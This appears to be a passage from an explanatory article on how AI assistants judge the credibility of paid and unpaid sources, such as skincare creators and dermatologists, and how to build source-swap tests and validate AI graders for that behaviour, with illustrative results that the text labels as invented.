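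The FTC demanded records from NewsGuard about its media ratings in May 2025, and NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. When the FTC approved a merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic, its conditions effectively barred Omnicom from using NewsGuard. NewsGuard sued in February 2026, accusing the agency of retaliating against its journalism. The FTC answered that it was investigating collusion in digital advertising and that NewsGuard couldn't show retaliation, as Foretek (2026) reports in *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation*.

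In April 2026 the FTC dropped its demand for records after settling with three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The settlement bars them from steering advertisers' money according to a publisher's journalistic standards unless the advertiser explicitly asks. A judge refused to block the FTC because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and in October the appeal judges questioned its lawyer about that harm, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. Separately, the media watchdog Media Matters won an injunction against an FTC investigation and kept it on appeal in October 2025 (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2025).

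Whoever is right about the ratings, the dispute gives AI developers a reason to keep their own judgements vague. Publishing a list of trusted skincare sources would make them an easy target for a lawsuit or a hostile official, while a preference inside a model is hard to find. A government agency that can punish a rater for its opinions is also a poor choice to hear appeals. An independent panel that publishes its decisions would be safer.

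### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution set out how the two companies want their models to behave. Both include rules on evidence and neutrality.

In the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to take an objective point of view by default. They should describe significant views fairly, especially those backed by reliable sources, and make clear how much support each has. On factual matters they should state the facts plainly and acknowledge scientific consensus. They must not steer users towards an agenda of their own. By default, instructions in web pages and other retrieved material carry no authority, but this rule doesn't cover how models should judge whether the material is credible.

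Anthropic published the current form of Claude's constitution in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence and reasoning, even where that conflicts with an official scientific or government body, and to disagree with experts when it has good reason. Claude should be sceptical of unreliable websites and balanced on contested questions, without pretending that the evidence is equally strong on every side when it isn't. Anthropic also warns that, because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing so.

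On the steroid question in 2018, OpenAI's emphasis on consensus would have favoured the official view, and Anthropic's rule would have allowed more weight for the patients' view, though the two companies' models might have given the same answer in practice. Neither document explains how to weigh a dermatologist who owns a brand against an unpaid enthusiast with a good record, or offers a procedure for a creator who thinks the model has misjudged her.

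### Which remedies would help

Publishing the assistant's criteria would be an easy first step. Ana could learn, for example, that the assistant looks for a link to a professional register, and add one. Sellers would adapt to the criteria too, so developers should choose ones that are useful even when people meet them only to score well. A brand that posts its full trial results only to be rated more highly still gives buyers useful evidence, while one that adds a block of frequently asked questions gives them much less.

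The model may not follow its criteria, so the assistant should also be able to give a specific reason for a judgement. For example, if it says "I gave her review little weight because the brand's website lists her as an adviser", the reviewer can dispute that fact. The developer can test whether the reason is genuine by removing the fact and running the request again. If the assistant still gives her review little weight, something else is responsible.

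Ana needs a way to get the error corrected. A developer can't easily correct a single error inside a trained model, but it can attach a verified note to what the assistant retrieves, such as "this pharmacist is not the creator who hid her sponsorships". EU law requires hosting services to give users reasons when demoting their posts for breaking the rules, and online platforms must also handle complaints. Ana isn't the assistant's user and hasn't broken a rule, so those duties don't clearly help her. A developer could still let verified people see and correct the basic facts it holds about their identity, qualifications and commercial ties.

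Brands would flood a complaints channel with objections to unfavourable answers. The developer should therefore correct factual errors when someone supplies evidence, but refuse requests to rank a product higher. It should also publish how many requests it receives and accepts, because outsiders need those figures to tell whether large firms get better treatment.

Outside audits can find patterns that no single creator could see, such as when a model rates pharmacists with foreign names as less credible. They are less useful for deciding whether the model treated Ana fairly. Auditors also need to test the product people use, because Khan and colleagues found that models' stated preferences often differed from the choices they made in realistic tasks.

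Khan and colleagues also suggest letting users adjust or override a model's source preferences. Someone might ask for reviews only from people who sell nothing, or for more weight on reviews from people with eczema. This would give more people a say in judging sources, but most people never change their settings, so the default would still determine what they hear. A user's preference also shouldn't change what the assistant reports as fact. If a user chooses to hear Maya's opinion of every collagen powder, the assistant should still say that trials haven't reliably shown fewer wrinkles.

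### False statements about named people

The law offers a remedy in the worst cases, since a false statement of fact that damages a person's or company's reputation can be defamatory. An opinion based on disclosed facts usually isn't, so "She secretly takes money from the brand" is far riskier than "I'd rely on an independent trial instead". In English law, the defendant normally has to prove that the statement is true, and a company that sues must show serious financial loss. EU data protection law also lets individuals ask for inaccurate personal data about them to be corrected.

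Claims against AI companies have been difficult to win. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a case over ChatGPT's false statement to a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court took into account that the journalist hadn't believed the statement and that OpenAI had warned about errors. A business that loses customers may have a stronger case. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google, alleging that customers had cancelled contracts because of a false statement in AI Overviews that the state's attorney general was suing the company.

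If an assistant made a million statements a week about who pays which creator, and 99% were correct, it would still make 10,000 false ones every week. Most of the people concerned would never hear about the errors, so lawsuits can't be the main form of accountability.

An assistant can avoid many of these risks by judging claims instead of people. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes the usual objection that a novice who tries to settle the issue herself is at a large disadvantage to the experts. An assistant that can read all 23 trials in a meta-analysis is at less of a disadvantage. If it says that independent trials haven't shown that collagen reduces wrinkles, it holds every collagen seller to the same standard, and anyone who knows of a better trial can point to it.

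The assistant will still have to judge people when it can't check what they say, as with Ana's report that a powder upset her stomach. It will also have to choose whose product to name, and that choice can reduce a small brand's sales even if the answer never mentions the brand.

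## Testing whether an assistant does this well

Ana can test how an assistant treats two people who make the same claim, even though she can't see how much weight it gives her. For a small test, she needs only a spreadsheet and access to the assistant.

### Seven behaviours to score

A tester should score these behaviours separately, because an assistant can do well on one and badly on another.

1. It notices a material connection when a page mentions one, and doesn't report payments that nobody made.
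2. It discounts in proportion, so that a paid recommendation counts for less than an unpaid one but not automatically for nothing.
3. It ignores follower counts where they are irrelevant, as with the question of whether a supplement regrows hair.
4. It doesn't count copies of one report as separate support.
5. It keeps sound claims made by paid speakers.
6. It preserves disclosures when it repeats a paid claim.
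7. It words its confidence to match the evidence.

Earlier studies cover parts of this list. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured source discernment, Pradhan and Goley used their Source Preference Index, and Wu and colleagues compared models' ratings of sponsored products with a rational model. None of these measures shows whether a disclosure reaches the user.

### Building a source-swap test

A source-swap test keeps a claim fixed, changes only the speaker, and measures how the answer changes. This one uses biotin, a B vitamin that companies sell for hair growth. The tester writes three versions of the claim:

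- True: "Biotin supplements can regrow hair in people with a biotin deficiency."
- False: "Biotin supplements can regrow hair in most people with hair loss."
- Unsettled: "This extract can regrow thinning hair", about a plant extract with an invented name.

Biotin deficiency is rare, and most hair loss is inherited. In 2017 Deepa Patel and colleagues reviewed 18 published cases in which biotin had improved hair or nails, and every patient had an underlying condition. Both the true and false versions of a claim about biotin help sell it, so a paid speaker has a reason to make either.

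The test includes the unsettled version because a model may already know the facts about biotin and could score well without considering the speaker. Medical benchmarks can have a similar weakness. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 only the first 40 or so words of difficult published cases. Its ten suggestions included the right diagnosis 42% of the time, so a high score on such cases may partly reflect good guessing. No model can know anything about an invented extract. The prompt can state that about half of such extracts work, which makes 50% the right estimate before anyone recommends one.

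The tester then attributes each version to four speakers, all with the same invented name:

- Lena Hart, a dermatologist who takes no money from supplement companies
- Lena Hart, a dermatologist whom the maker pays to promote this supplement
- Lena Hart, a beauty creator with 3 million followers, who bought the supplement herself
- Lena Hart, a beauty creator with 3,000 followers, who bought the supplement herself

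The two dermatologists differ only in payment and the two creators only in followers. Changing several things at once would make the results hard to interpret, since a single word can have a large effect. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that calling a group experts influenced models' answers more than making the group larger did.

The tester places the passage among the same few search results each time and asks, "Can this supplement regrow hair?" Every run needs a new conversation with the assistant's memory switched off. The tester should also vary the passage's position in the list, because models can favour certain positions. A fifth run with no named speaker gives a baseline.

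The tester should supply the passages privately, because posting them would add a false claim about hair loss to the web, where other assistants could find it.

### Invented results and how to score them

Testing one claim shows only how an assistant treats biotin. Suppose a tester writes 200 claims about different products, each in three versions, and collects one answer for each combination of version and speaker. The results below are invented. The first two columns of figures show how often the assistant endorsed the claim, and the last shows its average estimate of the probability that the unsettled claim is true.

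| Speaker | Endorsed true version | Endorsed false version | Estimate for unsettled version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None named | 84% | 14% | 50% |
| Independent dermatologist | 92% | 20% | 72% |
| Paid dermatologist | 74% | 12% | 58% |
| Creator with 3 million followers | 80% | 24% | 60% |
| Creator with 3,000 followers | 70% | 14% | 55% |

When the dermatologist was paid rather than independent, the assistant became more sceptical and also worse at telling sound claims from unsound ones. Its endorsement of false claims fell from 20% to 12%, but its endorsement of true claims fell further, from 92% to 74%, so the gap between the two shrank from 72 points to 62. A test with only false claims would make this look like greater care, and would give a perfect score to an assistant that rejected everything paid speakers said.

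The large following, by contrast, raised the assistant's endorsement of true and false claims by 10 points each. The assistant believed the famous creator more often but was no better at telling her true claims from her false ones, since the gap between the two endorsement rates was 56 points for both creators.

Three of the scores need extra runs:

- For noticing, the tester asks in a separate conversation whether the speaker has a financial interest. Asking beforehand in the same conversation could change the answer under test. Suppose the assistant spots 94% of the payments and reports one for 6% of the unpaid speakers.
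- For copies, the tester shows one article about the extract, then adds either four rewrites of it or four separate trials. Suppose the assistant's estimate is 60% with one article, 68% with the rewrites and 80% with the trials.
- For confidence, experts decide beforehand whether each claim is well supported, uncertain or unsupported, and graders sort the wording of the answers in the same way. Suppose the wording matches in 420 of 600 answers, is too confident in 150 and is too cautious in 30.

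| Behaviour | Calculation | Score | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices a connection | 94% − 6% | 88 points | 100 points |
| Discounts in proportion | (58 − 50) / (72 − 50) | 36% | 12% to 57% |
| Ignores follower counts | 60 − 55, unsettled version | 5 points | About 0 |
| Doesn't count copies | (68 − 60) / (80 − 60) | 40% | 0% |
| Keeps sound paid claims | 74 / 92 | 80% | 100% |
| Preserves disclosures | 54 / 200 | 27% | 100% |
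| Words confidence correctly | 420 / 600 | 70% | 100% |

The discount score is the paid dermatologist's influence as a share of the independent one's. Its target is a range because the right discount depends on how freely paid speakers recommend useless products. In the earlier serum example, a paid review had 12% of an unpaid one's influence if the reviewer praised almost anything, and 57% if she was fairly selective. The tester should set this range before seeing any results.

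Averaging the seven scores would hide the most useful result, which is that this assistant identifies payments very well when asked but seldom tells the user about them.

### How many disclosures survive

Disclosure survival is the share of answers using a disclosed paid claim that also repeat the disclosure:

survival = answers that repeat the disclosure / answers that use the disclosed claim

To measure how often disclosures reach the answer, the tester needs full pages and the assistant's own retrieval software, because a short ready-made passage skips retrieval, where disclosures often disappear. Suppose the assistant uses the paid dermatologist's claim in 200 answers. If her disclosure reaches the model's input in 120 of these cases and the answer in 54, the assistant has kept the disclosure in 54/200, or 27%, of its answers.

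Developers can split this result into two parts. Retrieval kept 120 of 200 disclosures (60%), and the model then repeated 54 of those 120 (45%). Better prompts could improve only the second part. A model that repeated every disclosure it received would still reach only 60% overall. Outside testers usually can't see the model's input, so they can measure only the overall rate.

Unmarked payments are harder to count. *Position* (2026), a paper on policy for generative engine optimisation, recommends relying on clear signals such as affiliate codes, sponsorship tags in a page's code and structured funding data. It also warns that too many labels can harm legitimate content. The tester should therefore also count false labels, because an assistant that called everybody sponsored would get a perfect survival score while defaming many of them.

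### How many answers the test needs

Suppose an assistant endorses a claim 60% of the time from one speaker and 50% from another. The number of independent answers needed for each speaker is roughly:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 60% and 50%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 385. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so a tester should plan for about 390. Detecting a difference of 5 points instead of 10 takes about four times as many. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) can do this calculation.

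Pairing reduces the number of claims the tester needs. In a source-swap test, the assistant answers the same question about each claim under both speakers, so the claim's difficulty is the same for both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such comparisons. Suppose the assistant endorses a claim only from the independent dermatologist in 15% of pairs, only from the paid one in 5%, and treats them alike in the other 80%. About 155 pairs are then enough to detect the same 10-point difference. If the two answers were unrelated, they would differ in half the pairs, and the tester would need about 390 again.

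The 155 pairs have to come from different claims. Asking about biotin 155 times mostly shows how the assistant answers one question. The earlier formula for the effective number of independent voices also applies here, with *r* as the correlation between answers to the same prompt. *Who Gets Named* (2026) used 120 prompts with 20 answers each. With a correlation of 0.258, its 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) had 8,830 answers to 350 prompts, equivalent to about 1,716 independent answers.

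A tester learns more from claims about creatine, retinol and zinc than from more ways of asking about biotin. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports a similar effect in tests of 100 maths problems. The typical random error in a model's score was 9.2 percentage points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates, but 2.7 points when they came from 100 templates.

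Repeats still help average out random variation between answers. Three answers per claim and speaker would be reasonable, as long as the tester averages them first and treats the claim as the unit when calculating uncertainty. Many researchers don't do this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

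### Choosing how to collect and score answers

In a forced-choice test, the model picks one of two conflicting statements. The test is easy to run and needs no grader. Schuster and colleagues showed every pair in both orders so that a preference for whichever statement came first wouldn't be mistaken for a preference between sources. But a forced choice can't show whether an assistant would have mentioned a disclosure or hedged its answer.

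Free text is closer to what users read, and people can score it for all seven behaviours. Two people should score each answer without knowing which condition produced it. They can judge endorsement and confidence from a copy with the speaker's name and job removed, then check disclosures in the full answer. Because specialists are expensive, a tester might have them score a few hundred answers, use those scores to check an AI grader, and have the grader score the rest.

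A live audit puts real questions to the product that people use, with real search results. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues opened a fresh, logged-out browser session for each question to ChatGPT and Gemini, so earlier conversations couldn't affect the answer. They also sent each question to the developer's API within a third of a second. On average, the browser and API versions of ChatGPT shared only 12.0% of the websites they displayed, and the two versions of Gemini shared 14.8%. The models behind them may have differed, but a tester who uses only the API can't assume that the results apply to the consumer product.

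Repeating a question matters more in live tests than in controlled ones. When the researchers asked ChatGPT the same question twice, about 18% of all the products it recommended appeared in both answers. This figure is a minimum because they counted two names for the same phone as two products. Asking three times also revealed about twice as many source websites as asking once.

In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced paid content in a live audit. They paid a Chinese marketing service to publish two articles about a fictitious company, then looked for other accounts that behaved like the ones that posted the articles. They found a network with hundreds of thousands of apparent paid placements. One headline template for a top-ten list of anti-wrinkle products had appeared 751 times on 215 accounts.

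The researchers then asked nine assistants the questions that the articles were written to answer. Network accounts had written 4.5% of the pages that the assistants cited and the researchers could retrieve. Including copies on other sites and every page that named the client raises the figure to 20%, but some of those pages were probably genuine coverage.

In a larger set of 334 answers, the assistants named the network's clients 52% of the time and leading brands 68% of the time. These answers came from only 14 questions. After allowing for that, the plausible difference ranged from 37 points in favour of the leading brands to 7 points in favour of the clients, so the audit can't establish which group the assistants tend to name more often. It also can't establish that the articles caused any of the mentions, since the researchers couldn't remove them and ask again.

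Song and colleagues saved real search results that their agents had retrieved, hid the web addresses and source names, and then restored them. Hiding the addresses and names weakened the agents' preferences for particular sites. A tester could do the same with saved results about biotin, changing only the speaker or the disclosure.

### What models say they trust

A model's stated preferences can differ from its choices, so the simplest test, asking the assistant whether it trusts popular creators, may not show how it treats them. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 models 15 pairs of source types and asked questions such as which source was more credible. They then compared the answers with what the models did when the sources disagreed about a fact.

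In 139 of the 195 cases, the model's stated preference matched the direction of its choices but was significantly stronger. In another 38, the model had a significant preference in one direction when asked and in the opposite direction when choosing. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B favored younger people over older ones in their choices but rated older people as more credible when asked.

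A model may have learned to describe good criteria for credibility without learning to apply them. Its stated criteria are still useful for finding the cause of a failure. An assistant that describes follower count as irrelevant but is influenced by it anyway needs a different remedy from one that describes popularity as evidence of expertise.

### How well AI graders agree with clinicians

AI graders make it practical to score thousands of answers, but they may have the same weaknesses as the assistant. A grader that gives famous creators too much weight could mark an answer as well supported because it quotes one. If the grader also overlooks disclosures, it won't flag an answer that leaves out a source's disclosure.

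Health benchmarks offer the best recent evidence on how far to trust such graders. Buckley and colleagues collected 9,217 scores that physicians had given to written answers, then had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 score answers using the same published instructions. The table shows the best of the three models on each task.

| Task | Physicians' agreement with each other | Best AI grader's agreement with physicians |
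|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing published cases | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Reasoning about teaching cases | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Diagnosing real emergency patients | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| "Landmark" cases, scored out of 19 | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Deciding how to manage a patient | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

These figures overstate how well the graders would do in practice, because a tester has to choose one before knowing which will do best. On the landmark cases, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with physicians only 28% of the time and GPT-5 only 30%. The largest shortfall was in deciding how to manage a patient, which is probably the task most like advising someone on a supplement. That gap was smaller on a measure that corrects for chance agreement.

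Buckley and colleagues improved a much smaller model, Qwen3-32B, by training it on physicians' scores from 2 to 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 percentage points and reached the physicians' own level on three of the five tasks. Giving the original model examples or a better prompt didn't help consistently. A developer who has dermatologists' scores for some answers could therefore use them to train a grader.

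AI graders can be too generous when judging confidence, the last of the seven behaviours. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted half of the user's final message in medical conversations and checked whether models acknowledged that something was missing. In a sample of 50 answers, four AI graders credited 66% to 84% with appropriate uncertainty. One independent clinician credited 52% and another 70%, so the graders were clearly more lenient than only the stricter clinician. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese health benchmark, every AI grader was harsher than the physicians' reference scores. Testers therefore need to check which way a grader errs on a particular task before correcting for leniency.

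The two studies also differ on whether graders favour their own developer's models. Afrasyab found some evidence that they do, and excluding the grader from each model's own developer changed which model seemed least overconfident. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic favouritism on the four tasks where they tested it. Using a grader from another company is easy and avoids this possible bias.

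How closely AI graders agree with people depends heavily on what the graders have to decide. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports that an AI grader and trained annotators agreed on 95% of 3,864 specific items. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of AI graders came within one point of clinicians' scores 79% to 93% of the time, with the lowest rates for safety and helpfulness. Matters of taste seem even harder to grade. In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), eight models chose between answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Even the most consistent models reversed about a quarter of their verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

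It is therefore better to ask a grader whether the answer mentions that the maker pays her than whether it treats its sources fairly. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a grader against physicians separately for each criterion, and cites a study in which the best of five graders matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria.

The tester can also check for a shared fault directly. Song and colleagues removed source names and web addresses before an AI grader judged how well each item met a request, so the grader couldn't favour a familiar site. The grader agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. For disclosures, the tester can delete the sentence about payment from 50 good answers and see whether the grader notices.

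Asking the same grader to rate a response again is a poor check, because a grader that overlooks a missing disclosure will usually overlook it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found on one benchmark that ten ratings by one model gave as much information as between one and two independent ratings.

### What published benchmarks leave out

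Tests of how models weigh sources mostly use short English texts and a single question. Health benchmarks cover more languages and longer conversations, but they mainly test medical knowledge and reasoning, not how models handle sponsored sources. An assistant could do well on both kinds of test and still repeat a sponsored claim from a video.

Video needs its own test, because whether a disclosure survives into the assistant's answer depends on where the creator put it. A tester could make four copies of one short video, each with the disclosure in a different place (the speech, the description, the picture or the platform's label), and measure how often it survives from each. If only the spoken disclosure survives, the assistant is probably relying on the transcript.

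An assistant can also disclose a creator's financial interest in its first answer but omit it later in the conversation. In a simple test, the user asks about biotin that a creator promotes, mentions that she likes the creator, and then asks which brand to buy. The tester checks whether the final recommendation still mentions the creator's commission and whether the user's fondness for the creator made the assistant more confident, neither of which a single-question test would catch.

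Tests for other markets need more than a translation from English, because the platforms, disclosure terms and laws differ. Tang and colleagues found that, for one set of questions, 27% of the citations from Baidu's assistant were to Baijiahao, a publishing platform that Baidu owns. Because they ran their tests from the United States, they couldn't include Doubao, a popular assistant that blocks access from outside mainland China. Testers in mainland China could include it, and would also know how creators there usually indicate that they've been paid.

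The hardest unsolved problem is who decides the right answer when experts disagree. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found that a grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. Either figure could be presented as the grader's main result. In *JHealthBench-L*, the final reference answers matched each of two physicians better than the physicians matched each other, so a grader can agree closely with the reference answers even when the experts behind them disagree.

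How much graders disagree can also depend on which model wrote the answer. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, had two groups of physicians score the same answers. Their agreement was poor on about 28% of the cases that Claude Opus 4.6 answered, compared with 5% to 7% for the three models on which they agreed most. A small difference between two models' scores may therefore reflect the choice of physicians more than a difference between the models.

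A tester can find a claim about biotin that nearly every dermatologist would call false, but researchers and the industry still dispute the trials on collagen and hydration. For disputed claims, the tester should report scores against each expert separately and credit answers that describe the disagreement accurately. The experts should declare their material connections, since a panel of industry-funded collagen researchers could build its view into the answer key. A key based only on official advice can also be wrong, as it would have been for steroid withdrawal in 2018.

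Published tests also go out of date quickly. When Maier and colleagues repeated the study of sponsored flights in May 2026, they could reach only two of its 23 models. They used the original study's grader, so that any change in the results couldn't be due to the grader, and also stored labels from two other graders. A tester should save every prompt, answer and set of search results, with the date and the model's name. Testers can then rescore old answers if a grader turns out to have been too lenient, even if the assistant is no longer available.
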